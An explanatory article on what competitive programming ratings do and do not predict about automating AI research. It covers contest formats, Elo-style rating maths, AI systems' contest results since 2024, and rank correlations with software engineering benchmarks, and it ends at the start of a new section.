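# What contest coding ratings do and do not predict about automating AI research

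## What a contest rating measures and what AI research involves

In competitive programming, contestants solve algorithm problems within a set time by writing short programs, which an automatic judge tests. The best-known contests are the frequent rounds on the websites Codeforces and AtCoder, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams. Codeforces and AtCoder use each contestant's results to calculate a contest rating, a number used to predict who will outperform whom. AI developers use the same contests to test large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the best AI systems now outscore the best human contestants.

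Forecasters care about contest ratings because they might help predict automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from choosing questions to interpreting experiments, with little human help. This could speed up AI progress a great deal, since AI systems would be building their own successors. AI researchers spend much of their time programming, so a machine that beats every human in a programming contest might later be able to do the rest of the job. Whether a contest win is evidence of that depends on what contestants do.

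### From statement to verdict

*Nile*, from the 2024 IOI, is a typical contest problem. The task is to ship artifacts along the river in boats that hold one or two each. Every artifact has a weight, a price for travelling alone and a lower price for sharing. Two artifacts may share a boat only if their weights differ by at most D. Given a list of values of D, the program must return the lowest total cost for each.

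The problem statement also fixes the format of the input and output, the size of the largest input, and limits on running time and memory. Much of the difficulty comes from those limits. A program that tries every pairing gives right answers on small inputs but takes far too long on large ones, so the contestant has to find a faster method. One such method is to sort the artifacts by weight and join neighbours that differ by at most D into blocks. In a block with an even number of artifacts, all of them can share. In an odd block, one must travel alone, and the program picks the one that adds least to the cost among those that leave the others able to pair up. If the program takes the values of D from smallest to largest, blocks only ever merge, so it never has to start again.

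*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a similar program written by one of OpenAI's models. The program earned all 100 points in a single submission, though it contains a comment questioning whether one of its own lines is right ("if no such node found, singled = 0?"). The comment didn't lower the score because nobody marks the code for clarity.

Contests grade a program with hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the contestant cannot see. Under the IOI's contest rules (2026), a program that breaks the time or memory limit on a test scores zero for that test. During the contest, the grading system reports the score and a short reason for any failure, such as a wrong output or a timeout, but never the test data. The contestant can then fix and resubmit the program, up to 50 times per problem.

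In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a method for rating AI models on Codeforces. They point out that the people who write hidden tests often design them to catch programs that are nearly right. They also checked 100 random problems and found that 30 accept more than one correct answer. For those, the organisers write a special judge, a small program that checks whether an answer is valid. Either way, a machine decides whether a submission is correct, and the result isn't open to dispute.

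### How the formats differ

The IOI gives partial credit. On each of two days, contestants have five hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 100 points, which the organisers divide among subtasks. These are often versions of the problem with smaller or simpler inputs, so a correct but slow program can still earn points. A submission's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask, and the contestant keeps the best result for each subtask across all submissions. In the rules' example, one submission earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, another earns 0 and 40, and the contestant ends up with 70.

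At the ICPC, teams of three students share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. Judges accept or reject each submission outright, so a partly correct solution earns no credit. The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and then by total time, adding 20 minutes for every rejected attempt at a problem that the team later solves.

Codeforces contestants compete alone, and a problem is worth fewer points as time passes and after each failed attempt. During a round they see results only on preliminary tests, so a solution that passes them can still fail the full set later. The site sorts its rounds into four divisions by difficulty. It also rates each problem, so that a contestant rated 1900 has an even chance of solving a 1900 problem at first sight.

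AtCoder's algorithm track works much the same way. An ordinary AtCoder contest in 2026 had six problems worth 400 to 800 points, a 120-minute limit, and a five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) had the same penalty but five harder problems, worth 900 to 2,500 points.

In the heuristic track, by contrast, contestants get a single problem for which finding the best possible answer is impractical, and they compete on how good an answer their programs find. Some of these contests last four hours, while one that AtCoder (2026) held in the summer ran for ten days. Under the rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants could resubmit without penalty and watch a provisional ranking, but the final ranking came from running each contestant's last submission on new inputs. Tuning a program to the provisional inputs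 could therefore hurt a contestant's final ranking. *ALE-Bench* (2025) packages 40 such problems as a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems.

### The rating formula

Codeforces ratings extend the Elo system, which chess players use, to contests with many participants. If contestants a and b have ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score of a against b is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra) / 400))

Ignoring ties, E is the probability that a finishes above b. It is 50% when their ratings are equal, about 76% when a leads by 200 points, and about 91% when a leads by 400.

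Take ratings of 2029 and 717. The gap is 1,312 points, and 1,312 / 400 = 3.28. For the stronger contestant the exponent is −3.28, and 10^−3.28 is about 0.0005, so E = 1 / 1.0005, or about 99.95%. The weaker contestant should finish ahead roughly once in 1,900 contests. (In late 2024, going by the percentiles that Quan and colleagues list, a rating of 2029 beat about 98% of Codeforces users and 717 beat about 24%.)

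In a round with hundreds of people, the site uses these pairwise probabilities to calculate each contestant's expected place, which is one plus the sum of every rival's chance of finishing ahead. Mike Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, gave an example from before one round, when "tourist", rated 3503, had an expected place of about 1.7, and "Petr", rated 3029, about 10.7. After the round, the site takes the geometric mean of the expected and actual places, so a contestant who was expected to come 16th and came 4th gets 8th. It then finds the rating that would have made 8th the expected place and moves the contestant's rating halfway to it, with a small correction against inflation.

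### Rating a model that never competed

Most ratings that developers quote for AI models do not come from live rounds. Someone gives the model the problems from past contests, works out the points it would have earned, and slots it into the human standings. Quan and colleagues sent each model's programs to the real Codeforces judge, with up to eight tries per problem, and then solved for the rating r that fits the model's rank m among n humans with ratings r1 to rn:

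m = sum over all humans i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − ri) / 400))

Suppose 1,000 humans took part, all with a rating of 1500, and the model came 91st. A rating of 1900 for the model fits that result, because each human would then have a one-in-eleven chance of beating it, and 1,000 / 11 is about 91.

OpenAI rated its model o3 slightly differently. It simulated 12 contests from the hardest division, allowed ten submissions per problem against the full tests, and chose the rating that made the model's ranks most likely. Speed was hard to score because a model can work on every problem at once, so OpenAI gave o3 the median score of the humans who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. Using o3's real thinking time, on a large enough cluster, would have produced a higher rating. Quan and colleagues instead assumed that every answer arrived within the first minute.

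These choices matter, and so does the choice of contests. In *CODEELO*, OpenAI's o1-mini had an overall rating of 1578, but 1197 on the combined rounds for the top two divisions and 1906 on Division 3. For most models, the estimates from single contests had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, and Quan and colleagues needed 54 contests to bring the error in the average down to about 50. Contests against humans also cannot measure how far above them a model is if it beats every human in every contest. A higher rating then always fits the results slightly better than a lower one, so the likelihood method never settles on a number.

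A rating also measures a whole system, not just the model inside it. The simplest measure of the model alone is pass@1, the share of tasks it solves with a single attempt each. On one problem in OpenAI's set, only 6 of o3's 1,162 attempts were correct, a pass@1 of about 0.5%. The rated system still solved that problem with its first submission, because it generated all 1,162 attempts and used a learned scoring function to pick the most promising. Generating and ranking so many attempts uses test-time compute, which is computing power spent while answering, whether on longer reasoning or on many candidate solutions.

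A model's harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results, can change its score just as much. The harness in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) runs for five rounds, each time submitting ten programs, passing the scores back to the model and asking for better ones. On the 2025 IOI problems, it raised a small model's score from 291 to 468 out of 600 without any change to the model.

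### Why points are not hours

A 1,300-point lead does not mean that one contestant is many times more productive than another. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody would change no prediction, and a rating of 3000 is not twice a rating of 1500 in any useful sense. The calculation also uses the order in which people finish but ignores the margin. If two contestants solve exactly the same problems in every round and one is always a minute sooner, their ratings will keep drifting apart for as long as they compete, even though the time saved is still one minute.

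Contest ratings also leave out code quality. Hidden tests check a program's outputs, running time and memory use. They do not check whether a colleague could understand the program a year later or whether it would fit into a million lines of existing code, because contest programs stand alone and nobody maintains them afterwards. Converting rating points into a speedup (how many times faster work gets done with AI than without it) would require timing people on the actual work.

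### What AI researchers do all day

The work of Ficek and colleagues is a decent example of AI research, and a convenient one here because it is about contest programming. They began by choosing a question to study, namely which components of a contest-winning system contribute to its success. This was hard to tell from earlier systems because they had combined several changes.

The team then designed experiments that included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A program earned 1 for full credit on a problem and 0 otherwise. To see what reinforcement learning added, the team applied it to four versions of the same small model, one that had not been trained on worked solutions and three that had, for different lengths of time. They kept the evaluation problems out of the training data because a model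 that had already seen them might score well from memory alone.

The team also had to write and debug code. They built a pipeline that packaged 22,000 old contest problems with their tests, and threw out problems whose verdicts were inconsistent. Computers were scarce even at Nvidia, whose Nemotron models the team used. They ran reinforcement learning only on the small model, partly because of how much computing the large one would have needed.

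The team also had to interpret its results. Reinforcement learning raised the small model's single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI from 46.7% to 48.5%. The gain is small and the measurement is noisy, and the team averaged its final scores over 1,000 runs. They suspected that the gain was small because the model was already strong from its earlier training, and because a single mark at the end of a very long answer gives it little to learn from. There is no judge to accept or reject this explanation, as there is for a contest program. The team then had to decide what to do next, and chose to build a specialised system for the 2026 IOI, where it outscored the top human.

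Contests exercise some of these steps and skip others:

| Step of AI research | Algorithm contest | Heuristic contest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No; the organisers choose it | No; the organisers choose it |
| Designing an experiment | Barely; contestants may invent test inputs | Partly; contestants compare versions of a program |
| Writing and debugging code | Yes, in short new programs | Yes, often in longer programs |
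| Running it on scarce computers | No; a run takes seconds | Barely; trials are cheap |
| Interpreting noisy results | No; the verdict is exact | Partly; scores vary with the input |
| Deciding what to do next | Within one problem | Within one problem, for hours or days |

The ratings in headlines come from the algorithm column, which properly covers only one of the six steps. Still, that step takes up a lot of a researcher's day, and the reasoning behind a solution like the one to *Nile* is surely useful elsewhere.

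Heuristic contests are closer to AI research. AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) describes their appeal as studying a problem, forming hypotheses, and repeatedly implementing and testing ideas. AtCoder ran the survey because some AI services can now carry out this whole process for long stretches, given only the problem statement, and it was considering separate divisions for people who compete with and without them. So AI systems already do something like experimental research when the goal is a single score that a computer can calculate with little compute. Researchers seldom have such a score. They have to decide what would count as progress, and they may have enough compute for only a few runs to test whether they have made any.

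### Three meanings of "predict"

People who claim that contest results predict automated AI research may have any of three relationships in mind, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The weakest relationship is agreement in ranking, where models that place high in contests also place high on other work, such as fixing bugs in an existing software project. Anyone with scores for enough models can check this. The rankings can agree even if contest skill does not help with the other work. Models with more computing power and better data tend to improve at many things together, and a contest rating could simply reflect that general improvement. If so, a developer who trains a model specially for contests can weaken the agreement by raising its rating without a matching improvement in other work.

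Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. It can be tested by training a model on contest problems and measuring its performance on the other task before and after. Ficek and colleagues found transfer between similar tasks. Training their small model on contest problems, none of them from the 2025 ICPC, raised its pass@1 on that contest from 16.9% to 51.0%. The same experiment with a research task instead of another programming contest would be much more informative about automated research.

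The third relationship is a steady lead time, in which success in contests precedes success at something else by a fairly constant interval. Forecasters want this relationship most, because it would let them predict when research will be automated. It is also the hardest to establish. A single pair of dates gives no reason to think the next interval will be the same, so a forecaster needs several earlier pairs from kinds of work that resemble research. Agreement in ranking doesn't establish a lead time. If every model today completed between 1% and 3% of some set of research tasks, the order of the models could match their contest ratings perfectly without indicating when any of them would reach 90%.

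## How AI systems came to beat the best human contestants

At the 2024 IOI, an OpenAI system finished in the middle of the field. Two years later an Nvidia system outscored every human contestant. The models improved a lot in between, and so did the methods for turning thousands of attempts at a problem into a few good submissions.

### Ten thousand programs, fifty submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode systems used the same basic method before today's models existed. They generated up to a million programs per problem, and a procedure engineers had designed by hand picked ten to submit. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, the second version reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

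OpenAI did something similar with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model that had extra reinforcement learning on programming problems. At the 2024 IOI it worked like this:

1. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model also wrote generators, which produce random test inputs, and validators, which check that an input obeys the subtask's limits. OpenAI kept 256 inputs per subtask, all of which had passed at least 75% of the validators.
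3. The system ran every program on those inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one cluster. Programs in the same cluster are probably the same solution written in different ways, so there is little point in submitting several of them.
4. It ranked the clusters by a learned estimate of their programs' quality. It deducted points for errors on the generated inputs, for failing the example tests that contestants can see, and for each program it had already submitted from that cluster.
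5. It submitted the top program for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks.

With the same 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile.

OpenAI also calculated the model's score under other submission methods. Fifty programs picked at random would have earned 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi could write enough good programs for a gold medal, but its selection method missed too many of them. Picking 50 at random scored about 206 points less than submitting all 10,000, and clustering and ranking recovered only 57 of those points.

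The Codeforces results are similar. Extra training raised the model's rating from o1's 1673 to 1807. A crude filter, which threw out every program that failed the visible example tests, raised it to 2092. That gain of 285 points was about twice the gain from extra training. The full selection method raised the rating to 2214.

### How o3 learned to check itself

For its next model, o3, OpenAI dropped most of this procedure. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each 2024 IOI problem, without splitting the problem into subtasks, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most compute to write. These submissions scored 395.64 points, more than o1-ioi scored with 10,000 submissions per problem.

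During reinforcement learning, o3 picked up a checking method that programmers also use. When an answer is hard to verify, it often writes a second, brute-force program that tries every possibility. This program is far too slow for the contest's largest inputs but simple enough to trust on small ones. For *Nile*, it could try every way of pairing up five or six artifacts. The model then runs both programs on the same small inputs and checks whether their outputs differ. In OpenAI's example, the inputs are random strings of up to four letters.

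OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning had replaced the hand-designed selection method. That seems right, but it's hard to know how much of the gain came from self-checking, because o3 also had much more training in general. OpenAI also ran o3 on these problems after the contest, while o1-ioi competed live. The training data for o3 ended before the contest, and OpenAI found none of the problems when it searched the data.

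### The contest record since 2025

At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system came sixth, behind five of the 330 human contestants. In September 2025, two companies entered systems in the ICPC World Finals, and both did at least as well as a gold-medal team.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* says the system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model. Both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 wrote correct programs for 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last one on the ninth submission. A human team would have received 160 penalty minutes for the eight rejected submissions but would still have finished first.

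Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, enough for second place among the university teams. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several AI agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts.

One of the ten problems Gemini solved was Problem C, which none of the 139 university teams solved. The task was to choose how far to open each duct in a network so that a set of reservoirs would fill as fast as possible. Because ducts can be partly open, there are infinitely many settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, used a standard technique to find the best duct settings for any given priorities, and then searched for the priorities that limit the flow most. The minimax theorem guarantees that this search leads to the answer.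 Gemini solved the problem in less than half an hour. Random guessing wouldn't produce a solution like this, although making many attempts does matter in these contests.

The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's programs were correct but did not check the system that wrote them, so the only account of how Gemini works comes from Google.

AtCoder's 2026 finals included an exhibition match between an OpenAI system and the human finalists in the algorithm division. OpenAI sponsored the event. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, as saying that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 plus a small harness for using more test-time compute, and that it could not have solved most of these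 problems six months earlier. On older contests it usually finished all the problems in under an hour. This time it needed about three hours for problem D and even longer for problem E, which no human solved.

In August, Ficek and colleagues ran Nvidia's system on the 2026 IOI problems while the contest was under way. It scored 535.4 points, and the best human scored 498.27.

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Human result |
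|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI's o1-ioi | 213 of 600 points | Gold threshold about 360 |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Sixth place | Five of 330 contestants did better |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| AtCoder algorithm finals 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | Best human scored 4,300 |
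| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | Best human scored 498.27 |

### Nvidia's loop

The Nvidia team published far more detail than OpenAI or Google did. For up to five rounds, its method repeats four steps: generate, select, submit and refine.

In an ordinary round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system discards any that don't compile. For variety, the system picks one program, then the one least like it, then the one least like both of those, and so on until it has ten. It groups each remaining program with the pick it most resembles, then submits the program in each of the ten groups that ranks highest on a rough measure of quality. The judge returns a score for each subtask. For the next round, the system gives the model the best score so far on every subtask and three earlier programs to build on.

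Ficek and colleagues tested the loop on the 2025 IOI problems with a small model and a large one. The large model's average score rose from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth. The small model started slightly higher, at 360.6, but finished about 34 points behind, so the large model seems to have made better use of the feedback. The loop helped much less on the 2025 ICPC problems, where the large model went from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. The team attributes this to the ICPC judge, which only accepts or rejects a program and so gives the model less information than subtask scores do.

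For the live run in 2026, the team increased the last round to 1,000 programs per problem, bringing the total across all rounds to as many as 1,800. In the team's earlier tests, the model averaged about 84,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. At that length, 1,800 programs would take around 150 million tokens per problem. Much as o1-ioi had, the model wrote programs to generate and validate test inputs, and the system used 100 of these inputs to choose the final ten submissions.

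To produce so much text in time, the team stored the model's internal numbers at lower precision. This reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it run 3.7 times as fast, and the team judged that extra attempts were worth more than better ones. At its peak, the system used 760 Nvidia GB300 chips.

The IOI did not supervise the run, and the score is not in the official rankings. The result doesn't look like a fluke, though. After the contest, the team ran the standard version of the loop five times on the same problems, and it averaged 521.72 points. The lowest score was 495.0, so at least one run would have lost narrowly to the best human.

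### A result that went out of date in three months

In June 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presented what looked like strong evidence that AI was nowhere near the best humans. The benchmark had 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, sorted by difficulty. "Hard" meant a rating above 3000, so even a contestant rated 3000 would have less than an even chance of solving the problem. Every model tested scored 0% on the hard problems. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium ones.

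Three months later, OpenAI's system solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals.

Part of the difference is that Zheng and colleagues' headline scores measured a single attempt with no tools, which cost about ten cents for o4-mini-high. This was a sensible way to study the model alone, and they found that extra attempts helped little on hard problems. But the lack of tools matters a great deal for some of the problems on which models did badly. One of their examples is a game in which two players take turns repainting coloured cells. The way to solve it is to write a brute-force program, run it on small boards, and notice that the values start to repeat every 34 cells. The models had to do this without the computer that human contestants use.

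Newer models score much higher on the benchmark. Ficek and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 83.8% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely available weights. But that figure covers easy, medium and hard problems together, so it doesn't show how many of the hard ones GLM-5.2 solved.

Individual problems are better evidence on this point. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase, describes a test with a problem from a Codeforces round of 21 November 2026. Of the 519 contestants, all from the top division, only the winner solved it, with ten minutes left. Five days later, without internet access, GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12 and a half minutes and Gemini 4 in 15 and a half. Both programs' outputs matched a brute-force solver's on all 10,000 small test cases, and each other's on six large ones. The testers didn't submit the programs to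 the Codeforces judge, and the contestants had two hours for seven problems, while the models had only one problem to solve. Even so, a problem that 518 strong contestants failed to solve almost certainly counts as hard by Zheng and colleagues' definition.

*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* came out in October 2026, two months after Nvidia's IOI result, but still cites the old 0% figure as evidence in a continuing debate about whether AI can match the best human programmers. A forecaster who accepted this would be more than a year behind.

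The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because "hard" has no fixed meaning. In *PerfArena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's programs passed 99% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5's 97%, on "hard" problems from LeetCode, a website for practising interview questions. Zheng and colleagues had left LeetCode problems out of their benchmark because those problems are easier. On an older benchmark called simply LiveCodeBench, the best score in September 2026 was 90.52%, according to Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models because the scores are so high. Neither result is strong evidence of how well models solve problems rated above 3000.

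### Heuristic contests

An OpenAI system came second in the heuristic track of AtCoder's 2025 world finals after working for ten hours without human help. It led early on, but a contestant known as Psyho overtook it.

The Japanese company Sakana AI has entered its system, ALE-Agent, in AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. The company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. In December 2025, the agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people.

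The December problem involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on up the chain. Contestants had to write a program that decides what to upgrade at each of 500 steps. Upgrades to machines high up the chain take longer to increase output, but their gains multiply, so the main decisions are which chains to invest in. The organisers expected contestants to compare many overall plans quickly and then refine the most promising ones.

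ALE-Agent's winning program relied on simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Most such programs change one or two steps at a time, but ALE-Agent's could also discard and rebuild large parts of the plan, which let it switch strategy late in the search. The system found this approach by writing several programs at once, summarising what had worked, and using the summary to write the next batch. Over the four hours it made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the whole run cost around $1,300.

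Two experts whom Sakana AI consulted interpreted this win slightly differently. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the heuristic contests at AtCoder, said that ALE-Agent had previously done well by executing expected solutions efficiently, and that this time it went beyond what the problem's author had in mind. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, was stunned by the result but did not find the experimental insight that the problem had seemed to require in the logs. In Nochide's view, the system made up for this with an overwhelming amount of trial and error, and humans still think more accurately.

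One win is also weak evidence of consistency. ALE-Agent's rating across all its contests was only 2592 at the time, which would have ranked it 66th among active contestants. The 2025 paper on *ALE-Bench*, the benchmark of old heuristic contests, also found that models did very well on some problems but were much less consistent than humans. The benchmark gives models a fixed amount of time to submit programs, see their scores and try again, then compares their results with those of the human contestants to calculate a number similar to a contest rating.

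For AI research that aims to improve a single number, such as a training program's speed, ALE-Agent's win is better evidence about automation than any result from the algorithm track.

### What the methods depend on

All of these systems rely on a checker that is exact, takes little compute and is available as often as they need it. They use it both in training and in the contest. Nvidia's small model, for example, made 1,024 attempts in every step of reinforcement learning, and each attempt had to be checked. During the contest, the systems use the judge's scores to guide the next round of attempts.

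Even without a judge, a system can build its own checker, because the statement of a contest problem defines exactly what a correct answer is. A system that can turn the statement into a slow program can test a fast one against it. Current models try to test their programs even when their tools are restricted. In the test that 网易 published, GPT-6.2 Astra could run commands but could not save files. On an easier problem from the same round, it wrote the expected answers into its code as conditions for the compiler to verify, which tested the program without running it. Claude Opus 5.5, with its tools switched off, worked on the hardest problem for seven and a half minutes and then returned a command to write a brute-force program and run it on the examples, instead of a solution.

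Many research questions have no equivalent of the brute-force program. A researcher has no slow but reliable way to check on a laptop whether a training method that helps a small model will also help one a hundred times larger. Somebody has to train the large model, perhaps only once, and the result may still be ambiguous. o1-ioi's score fell from 362 to 213 when it had fewer chances to check its work, which gives a rough idea of how much a system can lose. But o3 scored more with 50 submissions than o1-ioi did with 10,000. Better models need fewer checks, and how few they will eventually need is an open question.

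Medals, like ratings, depend on the harness and the computing budget. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a small Nvidia model earned 439.28 points on the 2025 IOI problems, about one point above the gold threshold. When Ficek and colleagues gave the same model a single attempt, it averaged 37.2%, or about 223 points, which is closer to what a user would get by asking once. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0 Pro scored 73% on five ICPC contests from late 2025, but it counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct.

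Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that their IOI comparison used the same time and submission limits but not equal resources. The difference in resources matters more for research than for contests. A company can lend 760 chips to a programming contest for two days, but an AI lab that used them to generate thousands of attempts at a research problem would have 760 fewer chips for running experiments.

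## Whether models that rank high in contests also rank high in software engineering

The usual measure of agreement in ranking is the rank correlation. Put n models in order on each of two tests, and let d be the difference between a model's two places. If there are no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

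Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks from a set of 15. The median was 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test would.

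Some of these correlations come from very few models, because Epoch required only that two benchmarks have at least five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

### One large component and one small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the benchmarks together using principal component analysis. This method gives each benchmark a weight so that the weighted sum of a model's scores captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

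The first component accounted for about half the variance, and a model that scores high on it does well on nearly all the benchmarks. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced maths problems, to 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source projects, has a weight of 0.23.

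The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It has positive weights on benchmarks where the model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (simulated office work, 0.42) and OSWorld (operating a computer, 0.35), and negative weights on the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26) and two vision tests. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the other end. Epoch estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the first component look stronger than it is.

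None of this evidence tests programming contests directly. Epoch combines benchmark scores into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified and several other engineering tests, but not Codeforces, the IOI, the ICPC or LiveCodeBench. The closest to a programming contest is a mock American school maths competition. Contest programming might well behave like maths here, since both reward long reasoning about a short, exact problem, while software engineering is closer to agentic work. This is a guess that these data can't confirm.

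### Newer models are better at everything

There is a bigger problem with these correlations. Imagine that companies release four models a year, and that each gets a contest score and an engineering score. In this invented table, the contest score comes first:

| Release year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10, 15 | 15, 25 | 20, 10 | 25, 20 |
| Year 2 | 40, 50 | 45, 40 | 50, 55 | 55, 45 |
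| Year 3 | 70, 75 | 75, 85 | 80, 70 | 85, 80 |

Within each year, the rank correlation between contest and engineering scores is exactly 0. Across all twelve models it is 0.90, because both abilities rise over time. Contest scores therefore wouldn't help someone choose between the Year 3 models for an engineering job. Someone could extrapolate from them to predict Year 4 engineering scores, but extrapolating from the year alone would work just as well.

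Epoch points out this weakness in its own analysis. One of its benchmarks, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those models in the same order.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation was still 0.71. For these benchmarks, release date therefore explains some of the agreement, but far from all of it. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, maths, science and short programming exercises. They don't include SWE-bench Verified, because Krakauer had scores on it for only about a fifth of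 the models.

Adjusting for release date doesn't remove the effect of model size. Companies often release a large model and a small one together, and the large one tends to do better on every task. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. A forecaster comparing this year's best models, which are similar in age and size, should therefore expect agreement below 0.7.

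Krakauer's results for separate periods also suggest that the correlation is weaker among newer models. On four benchmarks, it averaged 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four later ones. But Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning models

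For contests and engineering specifically, the best evidence comes from AI developers who publish both kinds of score. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared it with five other models, all from the previous eight months or so:

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Aider Polyglot |
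|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 | 50.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 759 | 38.8% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1134 | 42.0% | 49.6% |
| o1-mini | 1820 | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| o1 | 2061 | 48.9% | 61.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1 have the two ratings from the earlier Elo example, so Claude should beat R1 in only about one in 1,900 contests. Yet Claude fixed slightly more of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

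The rank correlation between the first two columns, contest rating and SWE-bench Verified score, is 0.03, but this figure is very unreliable because it depends heavily on one model. Without Claude, it is 0.80. The top three scores on SWE-bench Verified are also so close that chance could have put them in any order. If Claude had scored 48.8% instead of 50.8%, the rank correlation would have been 0.54. The rank correlation between contest rating and Aider Polyglot, a set of smaller code-editing exercises in several languages, is 0.71.

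In one case, a model that ranked in the bottom quarter of Codeforces users fixed bugs as well as R1 and o1, which beat 96% of users, so a high contest rating was clearly not necessary for that level of engineering. This is weaker evidence about whether a high rating is sufficient, because R1 and o1 were near the top on both measures.

The models were not all tested the same way. DeepSeek estimated its ratings from ten Division 2 contests with its own test cases. For SWE-bench Verified it used Agentless, a harness that takes the model through fixed steps (find the faulty code, propose repairs, check them). It copied the scores for OpenAI's o1 from official reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. Ratings for the same model also vary between sources. OpenAI's paper on contest programming rates o1 388 points lower than DeepSeek's paper does, and Quan and colleagues rated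 o1-mini 242 points lower. These differences are large, but far too small to close a gap of 1,300 points.

### A rating of 3206 and 8% on DeepSWE

By 2026, a model had appeared with a very high contest rating and a very low software engineering score, a combination not seen in 2025.

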